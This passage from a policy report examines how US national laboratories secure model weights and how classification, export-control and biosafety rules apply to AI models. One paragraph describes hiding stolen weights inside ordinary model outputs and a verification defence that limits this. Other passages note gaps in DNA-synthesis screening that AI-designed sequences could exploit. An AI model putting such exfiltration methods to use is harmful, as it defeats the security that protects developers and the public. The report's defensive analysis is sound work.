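| Language model, 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 minutes | 13 days |
| Genome model, 7 billion | 14 GB | 11 seconds | 31 hours |
| Interatomic potential, 15.8 million | 63 MB | Under a second | 8 minutes |
| Fusion surrogate, under 1 million | Under 4 MB | Under a second | About half a minute |

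Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Most of the laboratories' scientific models don't meet that condition. For example, a fusion surrogate is smaller than many of the plots researchers make with it. A laboratory that wants to keep one secret has to limit who can open the file, as it would with a confidential document.

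A thief can smuggle out even a large model's weights by hiding them inside ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes that a separate trusted server rerun the model on the same prompt with the same random seed and measure how plausible each word of the original answer was. Unaltered answers differ from the rerun only through small numerical noise, so an attacker who wants to stay undetected can hide information only within that noise. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for smuggling. For a terabyte model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, the paper estimates that theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

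Neither method does anything about someone who walks out with a drive. A terabyte now fits on a memory card.

### What the laboratories have

DOE laboratories run computers at several levels of protection. The open-science supercomputers, such as Aurora and Oak Ridge's Frontier, are built for shared use. The centre at Lawrence Berkeley alone serves about 10,000 researchers, most of whom log in from other institutions. These centres have fast networks because physicists and climate scientists move enormous datasets. It is ordinary for a terabyte to leave such a centre, and a one-megabit network cap would make the machines useless for their purpose.

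Shared machines keep each project's files separate, so users can't normally read another team's checkpoints. But they also have thousands of outside accounts whose passwords an attacker could steal. In May 2020, attackers used stolen logins to break into machines across Europe, and several European supercomputing centres cut off outside access, including the Swiss centre that later trained Apertus.

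Some systems are restricted but not classified. In May 2024, Sandia National Laboratories gave its employees a chatbot for sensitive but unclassified questions (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025). Classified networks are more tightly protected, with cleared users, guarded buildings and no connection to the internet.

Federal rules set minimum security requirements, and agencies choose their controls from a catalogue kept by the standards agency NIST, which groups them into low, moderate and high baselines. NIST (2026) is drafting additions for AI, and its January outline for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models assumes that they already meet the moderate baseline. RAND's SL4 requires the high baseline, so a laboratory at the moderate baseline is not claiming to stop a determined foreign intelligence agency. The security clauses of Executive Order 14363 require compliance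 with rules like these but do not set a security level for weights.

These rules mostly depend on how sensitive the data is. A model trained only on public papers can stay on an open machine however capable it becomes, unless someone decides otherwise. No public document bases the protection of a DOE-built model's weights on the model's capabilities, although laboratories may have internal rules that do.

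DOE's order on foreign-national access also requires laboratories to review foreign nationals before giving them access to non-public sites, information or technology, partly because sharing controlled know-how with them can count as an export. Since April 2025, US law has also barred most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three nuclear-weapons laboratories unless DOE grants a waiver. Rules for open research are much less restrictive. DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) says investigators on its large AI funding call need not be US citizens or permanent residents, and foreign institutions may join a team but not lead it.

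In that call, the Department of Energy (DOE) treats weight security as a research problem. One of the 21 topics is cybersecurity for AI-driven science, which Livermore's slides summarise as "securing model weights, data lineage, and autonomous-lab decision chains" across the laboratories. DOE expected to have $293.76 million for all the topics, and most first-year awards were to be $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months. An award of that size can pay for a demonstration but not for rebuilding a computing centre. Under another topic, DOE asks for AI tools that detect unusual behaviour on research networks. It wants them for reliability, but a tool that learns normal scientific traffic patterns could also help detect the theft of weights, which is hard where terabyte transfers are routine.

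### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The best-documented case of a government laboratory guarding model weights involves a commercial model. In early 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI named Microsoft as its partner for the deployment.

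In May 2025, OpenAI staff accompanied by armed security delivered the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. This is close to what the draft SL5 standard prescribes for large transfers, and it avoids sending the file over a network that someone might be watching. Vox doesn't report whether the drives were encrypted.

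Accounts of the next few months differ. Vox reports that researchers first used the model for a wide range of science and that Venado moved to a secure network in August. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3. If Vox is right, the weights were on a less restricted system for up to three months, though Vox also describes the laboratory's computers as closed off from the wider internet.

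The move cut off a number of unclassified projects, though Los Alamos had always planned it, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). The laboratory planned two new machines for 2026, one for weapons work and one for less restricted science, but most sites can't buy a second supercomputer whenever they want to isolate a model.

### Commercial commitments and breaches

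Commercial frontier labs have published more than government laboratories about their plans for guarding weights. When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing bandwidth. It aimed these mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers and did not promise to stop states that target it specifically. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined a "High" security standard and left the "Critical" one for later. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels, recommending roughly SL2 for models that give meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction and SL4 for models that could fully automate its AI research.

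A commitment of this kind shows what a company thinks it should be able to stop, but it isn't evidence that the company can. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states.

The same essay describes two security lapses. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The Mythos Preview breach happened the day Anthropic began the model's limited release, so a contractor's access made the restriction ineffective almost immediately.

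Neither account describes a theft of weights. The OpenAI hacker obtained the kind of know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider harder to contain than weights, and the group in the Anthropic case needed only access to the running model. Better protection for the weights file might not have stopped either of them.

### Are government laboratories safer?

The case for having the state guard the most capable models is reasonable, and much of it rests on what companies lack. Thiergart and colleagues describe their own five-tier vetting scheme as the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, and leave open whether any private scheme can be good enough. They also note that government contractors can get network encryptors certified by the National Security Agency, which are better than the ones their scheme requires of companies. In the essay *A Sprint Toward Security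 Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. A classified laboratory also has no customers to serve online. That is a large advantage, because RAND doubted that anyone could use off-the-shelf tools to defend an internet-connected system against a determined state.

RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In July 2025 DOE confirmed that attackers had exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to reach some of the department's systems, including some at NNSA, but said the impact was minimal. The attackers got in through a supplier's software, much as the Mythos Preview breach relied on a contractor's access.

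The advantages above apply only to the classified networks. The laboratories use open-science machines to train most of the models they plan to publish. These machines probably protect secrets less well than a good commercial data centre, because they have more outside users and fewer limits on what data can leave. No DOE laboratory appears to have published a rating of its systems against RAND's levels, so this comparison is based on the machines' purpose rather than on measurement.

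Moving a company's model to a laboratory doesn't make the model harder to steal. OpenAI kept its own copies of o3 when it delivered one to Los Alamos, and a thief needs only the least secure copy. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the standard routes to theft. Los Alamos can at most ensure that its own copy isn't the easiest to steal.

The claim holds best for weights that exist nowhere else, such as a version of o3 tuned on weapons data and kept on Venado's classified network. When a laboratory builds its own model, the protection depends on where training starts. If a team trains on an open machine and then moves the finished weights to a secure network, it has already stored months of checkpoints on a system that thousands of people can log in to.

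## Classification and export control applied to model weights

Classification and export-control law limits whom a laboratory may approve for access to a model, and sometimes whether it may publish the model at all. Congress and the agencies wrote these rules for documents, machines and computer programs. Since November 2026, none of the five main US regimes has had an entry written for model weights, so a laboratory has to work out how the existing rules apply to them.

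| Regime | Run by | What brings a model in | Effect of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | DOE | Weights that contain or reveal nuclear-weapon information | None: a leak doesn't lift the secrecy |
| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information | DOE | Sensitive but unclassified details of nuclear sites and materials | None without DOE's approval |
| 10 CFR Part 810 | NNSA, for DOE | Technology that helps a foreign nuclear programme | Public information is exempt |
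| Export Administration Regulations | Commerce Department | Technology or software on a control list, or a known weapons use | Published items fall outside the rules |
| Arms regulations (ITAR) | State Department | Items on the US Munitions List | Public-domain information is exempt, under a narrower definition |

### Restricted Data and its reviewers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. The regulation that implements the act, eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), defines "information" as facts or knowledge and "matter" as the documents and files that hold it. A weights file is matter, so it is classified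 if it "contains or reveals" classified information, whatever its format.

The definition of Restricted Data, read literally, would cover much of ordinary physics, so DOE works from presumptions. It presumes that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data, as are the properties of materials in a nuclear explosion if they are mainly useful for weapons. It presumes that basic science, civilian power reactors and magnetic-fusion technology are unclassified. DOE's Fusion-FM model concerns magnetic fusion, so the presumption favours treating it as unclassified. Neither list of presumptions includes inertial fusion.

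Trained staff called derivative classifiers make routine classification decisions. eCFR's *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI* allows contractor employees to do this work, but only in subjects they know and only by applying a classification guide or an existing marked document. If no guidance fits, the question goes to DOE's Director of Classification. The director has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance covers the information and 90 days to rule on anything new. Until then, the laboratory must protect the material as at least Secret.

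A higher authority, either the director or a DOE official with delegated power, must review any matter that potentially contains Restricted Data before its public release. This is the firmest pre-release check on a DOE model described in any public document. The word "potentially" weakens it, because someone on the model team has to suspect a problem before a reviewer sees the model.

The duty also covers material from the open literature, some of which is still classified even though anyone can read it. A document that incorporates such material needs review. Reviewing a report with 50 references is manageable, but Argonne planned to train AuroraGPT on about 100 million papers. No public document shows how a laboratory applies the rule to a training set of that size.

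DOE also controls some unclassified nuclear information, such as details of how a site protects its plutonium. These rules were last significantly amended in 2010, according to PolicyRisk, long before laboratories trained language models on their archives. A model fine-tuned on security assessments might repeat parts of them to someone not authorized to see them, and a classification reviewer who looked only for Restricted Data could miss this risk.

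### Foreign nuclear programmes, exports and arms

10 CFR Part 810 requires American people and companies to get the Secretary of Energy's authorisation before they help, directly or indirectly, to develop or produce special nuclear material outside the United States. A general authorisation covers much civilian work with listed countries, and other cases need specific approval. The rules cover know-how as well as equipment. Prometheus, one of the model teams the Department of Energy (DOE) lists, works on the design and operation of nuclear power plants. DOE presumes that information about civilian reactors is unclassified, but Part 810 still covers reactor technology. Sending unpublished weights from such a project to a foreign partner could therefore require authorisation.

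The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. An unlisted item can need a licence if the exporter knows it is for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items. The US Munitions List includes software that simulates the effects of nuclear explosions, so a surrogate model for such software could fall under ITAR even if the laboratory built it for peaceful research.

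Under the EAR, a laboratory that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States has made a deemed export to that person's country, even if nothing leaves the building. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose. The rule doesn't cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer can run but people can't easily read.

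Model weights fit poorly into the distinction between object code and source code. Like object code, they can't be read by people, but anyone who has them can study and alter the model, as with source code. If weights are technology, letting a foreign colleague open the file may count as an export.

According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has long treated offering software for download abroad as an export. It has not treated the use of software on an American server as an export, provided the user can't download the program and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. A laboratory could therefore let a foreign partner query a model whose weights it couldn't send. It would still have to check the model's answers, because they can contain controlled technology.

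### Published information and fundamental research

The EAR do not apply to published technology or software, or to the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Both exclusions are consistent with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It said that these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that if national security required control of federally funded work at universities and laboratories, the government should classify it. Agencies were not to otherwise restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provided for it.

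This policy protected scientists from officials who wanted to keep unclassified papers from foreigners. It also left few options between secrecy and openness. A model that contains no classified information but could help someone do serious harm falls between the two.

The research exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled software that the team used to get them. A team can lose the exclusion by accepting restrictions on publication. DOE has one standard agreement for open-science AI projects with companies and another for non-open ones, and a team that signs the second may give up the exclusion along with its right to publish.

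Under the EAR, a national laboratory's own system for releasing information determines which of its scientists' work counts as intended for publication. ITAR's research provision is narrower because it refers to accredited universities, so a national laboratory may have to rely on official approval for public release instead.

### The short life of 4E091

Export law explicitly covered model weights for a while. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned advanced chips but also created export entry 4E091. *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, described the rule as the first export control on AI models. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and required a licence for every destination. BIS would normally approve exports to a list of allied countries and refuse the rest.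 The weights counted as technology, so deemed exports could occur, but permanent, regular employees of companies based in the listed countries needed no licence.

The entry did not cover published weights, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not apply to published technology. A developer would have needed a licence to send closed weights to a colleague in Geneva, but could have posted the same weights publicly without one.

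Two further provisions followed from that exemption:

- The threshold rose with the best published model. If somebody had published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with less would have dropped out of the control. A government laboratory that published a very large model would have loosened the rules for every company.
- A model built on published weights stayed exempt unless its developer added a great deal of training. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of what the most advanced open-weight model had taken, whichever was higher.

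No one ever had to comply with the new licence requirements. Developers had until 15 May 2025 to meet them, but on 13 May Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The announcement didn't remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. A year later GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The same month, BIS reminded exporters that its older regulations still applied (Miller & Chevalier, 2026).

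A new interim rule formally removed 4E091 and most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule mainly concerns chips and the data centres that rent them out to companies based in China and other restricted countries. BIS (2026) did not mention weights when announcing it. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

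Weights can still fall under other export control entries if they contain controlled technology, but their size and training compute no longer matter. Most laboratory models were below the old compute threshold anyway. For example, training a fusion surrogate with a million parameters for 1,000 passes over a million examples takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, less than one ten-billionth of that threshold.

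### The order of the questions

A laboratory that wants to publish a model could ask its questions in this order:

1. Who will see the code, data and weights, and what are their nationalities? This has to come before the work starts, because a deemed export happens when somebody shares the material.
2. Could the weights contain or reveal Restricted Data? If so, the team needs DOE's answer before it does anything else, since no exclusion for public information overrides the secrecy.
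3. Could they reveal controlled unclassified nuclear information?
4. Would sharing them help a foreign nuclear programme under Part 810?
5. Are they on the US Munitions List? This comes before the Commerce list because items under ITAR generally fall outside the EAR.
6. Are they on the Commerce list, or does the laboratory know of a weapons use?
7. Does an exclusion apply, and has anyone accepted a restriction that would defeat it?

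### A fusion surrogate with a foreign team

Suppose a DOE laboratory trains a surrogate model for laser fusion on a million runs of a simulation code. The code is unclassified but export-controlled, and exporting it requires a licence for India but not for Canada. The team wants to publish the model's weights. It consists of four American citizens, a Chinese citizen with permanent US residence, a Canadian and an Indian.

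The Chinese scientist counts as a US person under the EAR, and the Canadian needs no licence. The Indian scientist needs a licence to read the source code, but may be able to run a compiled copy without one if no controlled technology comes with it. Sharing a manual that explains the controlled methods could need a licence even if sharing the program doesn't. If a colleague gave the whole team access to the source code on the first day, the laboratory may already have broken the law, and publishing the surrogate later won't undo that.

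Classification is the hardest step. Because DOE has no general presumption for inertial fusion, a classifier has to compare the model with the relevant guide. Some material properties at the pressures of a laser implosion are also useful in weapon design. Each of the million runs might be unclassified by itself, but a user could query the surrogate millions of times and try to infer the material properties built into the code. The classifier would need a physicist to attempt this, ideally one who knows the correct values and can tell whether the attempt worked.

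If the model passes, the next steps will probably be quick. A laser-fusion surrogate is unlikely to reveal how a site guards its plutonium. Part 810 doesn't cover fusion reactors themselves, though it does cover some supporting technology. ITAR would matter if the surrogate could also predict the effects of a nuclear explosion, which it can't in this example.

The surrogate then needs its own classification under the EAR, because it is a different item from the code. Export entries often describe what software does, so a surrogate that does the same job as the original code might fit the same entry. A surrogate that predicts the energy yield at a single laser facility probably wouldn't. If the team can't tell, it can ask BIS to classify the surrogate.

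The research exclusion may make that ruling unnecessary, because the team intends to publish and the weights are a result of its research. However, if the code came with a condition that its owner could veto publications, the team has accepted a restriction and may have lost the exclusion. A quick check for accidentally included trade secrets would not affect the exclusion.

Suppose a laboratory plans to publish a model's weights but decides to keep them private after a late misuse test goes badly. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can then apply to the weights, and an Indian scientist who helped to train the model may need a licence to keep working on it. The laboratory could avoid this problem by applying for the licence early, but a busy team has an incentive not to look for reasons to withhold the model.

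In the original case, the laboratory can probably publish once DOE has cleared the weights. The laboratory could complete all seven steps without anyone measuring whether the surrogate helps a weapons programme.

### Do weights inherit the status of their training data?

None of the five regimes has a general answer to whether model weights are controlled. Under the classification rules, the status of a file depends on what it contains or reveals, so training on secret data doesn't automatically make the weights secret. But the rules also require a laboratory to protect unreviewed matter at the highest classification level of the information it might contain, so in practice a model trained on Secret reports should be treated as Secret until a classification reviewer decides otherwise.

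It would be risky to clear such a model just because testers failed to extract secrets from it. A few failed attempts can't rule out an occasional success, and better extraction methods may appear after release. A model that is too small to memorise its training data isn't necessarily safe either. A surrogate can reproduce the relationship between inputs and outputs, which may itself be the secret, without storing any individual run.

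A classification reviewer can move the classified passages of a document into a separate addendum and release the rest, but no reliable equivalent exists for model weights. A laboratory that finds a classified report in the training data would normally have to remove the report and train the model again.

Under 4E091, whether a derived model inherited its parent's export status depended on a count of training operations. A model derived from published weights stayed exempt unless its added training exceeded a limit, and a controlled model made abroad stayed controlled after fine-tuning. This rule was simple to administer, but a small amount of fine-tuning on data that contains a secret can add that secret to a model while staying far below any compute limit. A rule based on content would be better for laboratory models, though much harder to apply.

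### Can unclassified facts add up to a classified answer?

Under the regulation, unclassified information can become classified when it is combined, in two ways. In classification by association, two or more unclassified facts become classified when someone combines them in a particular way. In classification by compilation, a large collection of similar unclassified items becomes classified because its selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. A derivative classifier can decide a case of association. A case of compilation requires a classification guide that covers it or a decision from the Director of Classification.

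The government made a similar argument in court in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used interviews and public sources. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government conceded that the information was in the public domain but argued that the danger lay in bringing certain concepts together for the first time. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court settled the question.

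Morland's article presented one arrangement of facts, which a classification reviewer could read. A language model combines facts on request and can produce an enormous number of arrangements that nobody has read yet. The compilation rule may suit training data better than weights. A collection of every declassified report on one weapon component is plainly a selection, although a general web crawl hardly is. A reviewer can inspect that collection before training, when removing part of it is still easy.

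The rule can't cover every model trained on a wide range of text. The director must consider whether information is already so widely known that classifying it would discredit the classification system, and cannot classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need. These limits are sensible because without them the rule would make a good university library a classified compilation.

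### What if a public model produces Restricted Data?

Suppose a laboratory has published a language model. A user asks it about the history of physics, and the answer includes a correct, classified detail of a weapon. The model inferred this detail, which was not in its training data.

Zhang and Henderson of Princeton argue that such an output may well count as communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled it from public sources. If the model is closed and a company can filter its answers, perhaps only the outputs are "born secret". If the weights are public and anyone can retrieve the information, the weights themselves may have been classified from the moment training encoded it, in which case the laboratory published a classified file without knowing it.

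Zhang and Henderson's reading is plausible but untested. The *Progressive* injunction came from a trial court and doesn't bind other courts. The criminal provisions they cite require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so, and a team that had its model reviewed in good faith would have a strong defence. Zhang and Henderson reply that the judge in 1979 inferred the reason to believe from the nature of the information, and add that a developer who has publicly warned of nuclear risks would find it harder to claim ignorance.

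DOE's regulation restricts the classification of privately generated information more than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify such information, the decision must be in writing, and DOE must then publish a notice. Work under a government contract goes through the ordinary classification process, so DOE could act faster on a laboratory's model than on a company's.

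A laboratory would have trouble repairing the damage if a model it had released leaked a classified detail about nuclear weapons. The detail stays classified after the leak, and people with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or deny that it is correct. If the laboratory withdrew the model and gave nuclear secrets as the reason, it would come close to confirming the detail and would tell everyone with a copy what to look for. It might have to replace the model without saying why. The Department of Energy can consider declassifying the detail if the disclosure is authoritative enough, and an answer from a weapons laboratory's model would carry more authority than one from an ordinary chatbot.

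Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) covers tests for nuclear risk. Such tests are the obvious way to find out before release whether a model will reveal sensitive nuclear information, but the classification rules don't require them.

Courts might also limit what the government can do about models outside its laboratories. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It also treats a restriction on releasing open models as prior restraint (censorship before publication), which American courts rarely allow. This matters less for a laboratory that works for the government, since the laboratory can decline to publish its own model, but a university partner with its own copy might object to such a restriction.

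### The argument that these regimes already suffice

A laboratory director could reasonably ask why a model needs a separate misuse review when the laboratory must already follow five sets of rules. The argument depends on five premises.

1. *The rules cover the dangerous material.* For nuclear weapons this is largely true, since the definition of Restricted Data takes in "all data" on their design. Export lists also cover many chemicals, machines and kinds of software. But they list known items. A general skill, such as finding flaws in unfamiliar software or correcting a novice's mistakes step by step, doesn't have to contain any listed information. DOE's classifiers can't fill the gap by stretching their authority, because the regulation forbids classifying information as Restricted Data to hold back something that needs no protection on national-security or nonproliferation grounds.

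2. *A qualified person will review the model.* DOE laboratories have trained classifiers and export-control staff, which most companies and universities lack. However, a model reaches a classifier only if it might contain Restricted Data. A nuclear-physics team will think of this. A team that trains a general assistant on the laboratory's reports might not, and its model could hold a wider range of sensitive material. A laboratory could fix this cheaply by sending every model to a classifier before release, and some may already do so.

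3. *The reviewer can tell what the model contains.* This is the weakest premise. A classifier can read a 300-page report, but reading 70 billion numbers reveals nothing about what a model can do. The classifier can inspect the training data, which is a useful check if the team kept good records. But models also combine what they have learned, and those abilities show up only in tests. The classification rules specify who must review a file and what training they need. They don't say what to ask a model, how many times to ask it, or whether to remove its refusals first.

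4. *Controls on recipients keep the model from the wrong people.* Licences and deemed-export rules can do this while the weights are private. They stop working when the laboratory publishes. The exclusion for published items made sense for papers, which a reader had to understand and put into practice. A published model can do part of that work for the reader.

5. *The penalties make people careful.* A wilful violation of the EAR can bring up to 20 years in prison, and disclosing Restricted Data is also a crime. Such penalties deter deliberate leaks and encourage people to ask before sharing a file. They can't deter a scientist from releasing an ability that nobody knew the model had. They may even discourage testing, since a team that finds something classified in its model has to stop work and secure every copy.

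Defenders of the existing system reasonably reply that a company can rewrite its own safety rules under commercial pressure, while a DOE laboratory can't waive classification review because a competitor is about to publish. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may already impose a "hard stop" on releasing certain capable models. Violating the Act can carry a prison sentence, unlike violating a company's voluntary rules.

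The reply is convincing for nuclear-weapon information, where a DOE laboratory is under stricter obligations than any company that relies only on its own policy. It is much less convincing for cyberattacks, or for chemistry that appears on no control list. In those areas, a company that has promised to test for dangerous abilities may examine its model more closely than the law requires of a laboratory.

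The two approaches would work well together. A laboratory could give its classifier the results of a capability test along with the list of training data. The classifier could then judge the model's actual answers, which is much closer to what classifiers already do. DOE would have to write guidance on which tests to run, and some of that guidance would be classified.

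## Biosafety rules and biological models

Before an experiment starts, a biosafety committee judges what it could produce, whereas a classification officer judges what a file contains. Laboratories with biology programmes have worked under biosafety committees for decades, so biosafety review is a natural starting point for reviewing biological foundation models. However, nearly all biosafety rules concern living organisms, toxins or the DNA needed to make them, rather than models trained on genomes.

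### Containment, listed agents and committees

The United States has no general biosafety law with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). It relies on a mix of federal law, guidance and self-governance, most of which doesn't cover privately funded research.

Laboratories grade their containment from biosafety level 1 to level 4. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 2 is for microbes that cause moderate disease. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The air in these laboratories flows inwards so that it can't carry microbes out. At level 4, staff who work with viruses like Ebola wear full-body suits with their own air supply or use sealed cabinets.

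The select-agent list names several dozen especially dangerous microbes and toxins. A laboratory must register with the government before possessing, using or transferring any of them, and staff with access must pass a federal security check. These rules also legally bind private laboratories. They cover DNA and RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but not a computer file containing the same sequence.

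An institution that receives money from the National Institutes of Health for work with engineered or synthetic DNA must have a biosafety committee to review individual experiments. The committee must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution. It mainly checks whether scientists can do the work without infecting themselves or anyone else.

### The 2024 policy on dual-use research

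Containment can't stop someone from misusing a published result. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) addressed that risk for federally funded research and split the work it covered into two categories.

- **Category 1** covered select agents and certain other dangerous microbes. The experiment also had to be reasonably likely to have one of nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, and to yield something that others could misuse with little or no modification.
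- **Category 2** covered pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. It applied to work likely to make them more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity, and to work that would revive an extinct one such as the 1918 influenza virus.

The scientist assessed the project first. A review committee at the institution then checked that assessment, weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency had to approve the plan before the experiment could start, and a department-wide panel also reviewed the plan for Category 2 projects. If a project came to fall into either category after it had started, the scientist had to stop and report it.

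Purely computational work was outside both categories, but the policy's voluntary guidance encouraged institutions to oversee computational research that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel biological agent or toxin. The institution would decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and datasets responsibly. This oversight is close to what a laboratory would need for a biological foundation model.

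### The 2025 order and the policy that replaced the old one

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order required agencies to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The term covers work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and could have significant consequences for society. The White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The order does not mention AI or computational research.

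The replacement policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project might count as such research, a new independent review body has to examine it and advise the funding agency before any money is awarded. The body should normally answer within 90 days.

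The policy also drops the list of agents, a change it describes as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It covers research with any biological agent if the research could have one of seven outcomes and cause significant harm to society. Scientists therefore have to consider what an experiment might do, rather than look up the agent's name, to tell whether the policy covers it.

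Each institution that receives federal life-science funding must set up a review committee of at least five experts with no conflict of interest. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and up to five years of future funding. The policy expressly includes scientists at government-owned laboratories run by contractors, so it applies to most of the DOE laboratories.

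Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to finish their guidance. The suspension in the 2025 order remains in force until they finish it and the review system exists.

The new policy is more permissive toward computational work than the old one. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs novel biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. If a proposal includes plans to make or modify the designed agent, the ordinary rules apply. The policy has no equivalent of the 2024 guidance that encouraged institutions to review risky models. Instead, the White House science office is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. As Nextgov noted in *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy alludes to the risks of AI without calling for a ban on its use in hazardous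 biological projects.

### DNA-synthesis screening

Someone who designs a dangerous sequence on a computer still has to make it. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known pathogens and toxins and check who is buying.

Executive Order 14292 gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework for this screening. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. From October 2027, when it takes full effect, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. An approved supplier has to do the following:

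- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) to a screening service that NIST has verified
- verify the customer's identity
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities
- keep the records for at least eight years

The old framework relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that under the new one, NIST will set the standards and red-team the screening services, while the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. These must not run any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

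The main gap is that the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. A supplier that serves both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier selling to US and foreign customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that US rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

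Biological models could make screening harder. Screening software largely looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and a model might propose a sequence that has the same function but looks quite different. NIST is to maintain the list of worrying sequences and the algorithm for detecting them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also wants the law to authorise NIST to test screening services on AI-designed sequences, which would show how large the problem is.

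### Where a biological model falls

| Rule | What brings work under it | Effect on a biological model |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | Handling a biological agent | None |
| Select-agent rules | Possessing, using or transferring a listed agent or toxin, or infectious DNA | None, because sequence data isn't an agent |
| Biosafety committees | Experiments with engineered or synthetic DNA | None until someone makes the DNA |
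| 2024 dual-use policy (replaced) | Certain dangerous agents combined with certain outcomes | Voluntary review |
| 2026 high-risk research policy | Research with any agent that could have one of seven outcomes | No prohibition, unless an entity of concern is involved |
| Synthesis screening | An order for DNA or RNA under a federal grant | None on the model, but it applies to designs that someone orders |

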